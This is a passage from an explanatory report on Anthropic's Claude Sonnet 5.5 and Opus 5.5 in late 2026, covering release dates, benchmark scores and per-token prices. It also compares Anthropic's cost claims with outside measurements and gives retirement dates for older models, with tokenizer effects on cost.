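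### Sonnet 5.5

Opus 5 followed in July at $5/$25, judging by its earliest retirement date and later price comparisons. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and cut the price to $4/$20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less than Opus 5 on typical workloads. List prices fell only 20%, so the rest of the saving has to come from using fewer tokens and from cached input, whose price fell by 60%.

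Sonnet 5.5 came six days later at Sonnet 5's price of $2/$10. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) recommended it for well-defined everyday tasks, bug fixes and polished documents, and Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement. It reported that Sonnet 5.5 was two points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a much harder version of the command-line test, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5.5 also matched Opus 5 in computer-security skills, so Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards than any earlier Sonnet.

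Artificial Analysis scored Sonnet 5.5 at 56 and Opus 5.5 at 58 on the index. Sonnet 5 scored 38 on the same version, down from 53 in June, because the newer version was harder. Sonnet 5.5 closed 90% of the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5.

Outside measurements of Sonnet 5.5's token use and cost are less favourable than Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that the model "typically needs far fewer tokens" than Sonnet 5 for the same work and costs up to 30% less per task. But Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5.5 at max effort used the most output tokens per task it had ever seen, according to a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Japanese developer suwa_nobu could reproduce the 30% saving only on work with set procedures, as reported in *Claude Sonnet 5.5 の「最大30%安い」は、手順のある仕事でだけ再現した*.

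These findings can all be true. Anthropic qualified its claim with "typically" and "up to", and the index consists of hard tasks that Artificial Analysis ran at the most expensive setting. Customers may well see the saving if they use Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort for routine documents, but probably won't if they leave it at max on difficult problems.

Even so, Sonnet 5.5 can use more tokens relative to Opus than Sonnet 4.6 could and still cost less. Its price per token is half that of Opus 5.5, so it costs less unless it uses at least twice as many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives 260 million output tokens for Opus 5.5 on the index, so Sonnet 5.5 would have to write more than 520 million before its output cost more. "Narrower than ever" was a fair description in February 2026, but the price difference has since widened.

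### What is still on sale

Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Requests to Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service now fail. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 remain available, and as of early December Anthropic had not announced a retirement date for either. It gives at least 60 days' notice, so to retire them on the earliest dates below, it would have to announce Opus 4.6's retirement by 7 December and Sonnet 4.6's by 19 December. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud follow separate schedules.

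Anthropic listed these prices per million tokens in late November.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $0.30 | 17 February 2027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | 28 September 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | 5 February 2027 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | 22 September 2027 |

Sonnet 5.5 is a third cheaper than Sonnet 4.6 per token, but the saving on the same text is smaller. The instructions for Anthropic's text-editing tool take up 745 tokens on the 4.6 models and 974 on all later ones, 31% more, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also use the new tokenizer. If so, text that costs $3 to read on Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $2.60 on Sonnet 5.5, 13% less. The same text costs $5 on Opus 4.6 and would cost about $5.20 on Opus 5.5, so the September price cut roughly cancelled out the tokenizer's effect.

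However, rereading cached text costs less on Opus 5.5 than the $0.30 Anthropic charges on Sonnet 4.6, at about $0.26 even after adjusting for the tokenizer.
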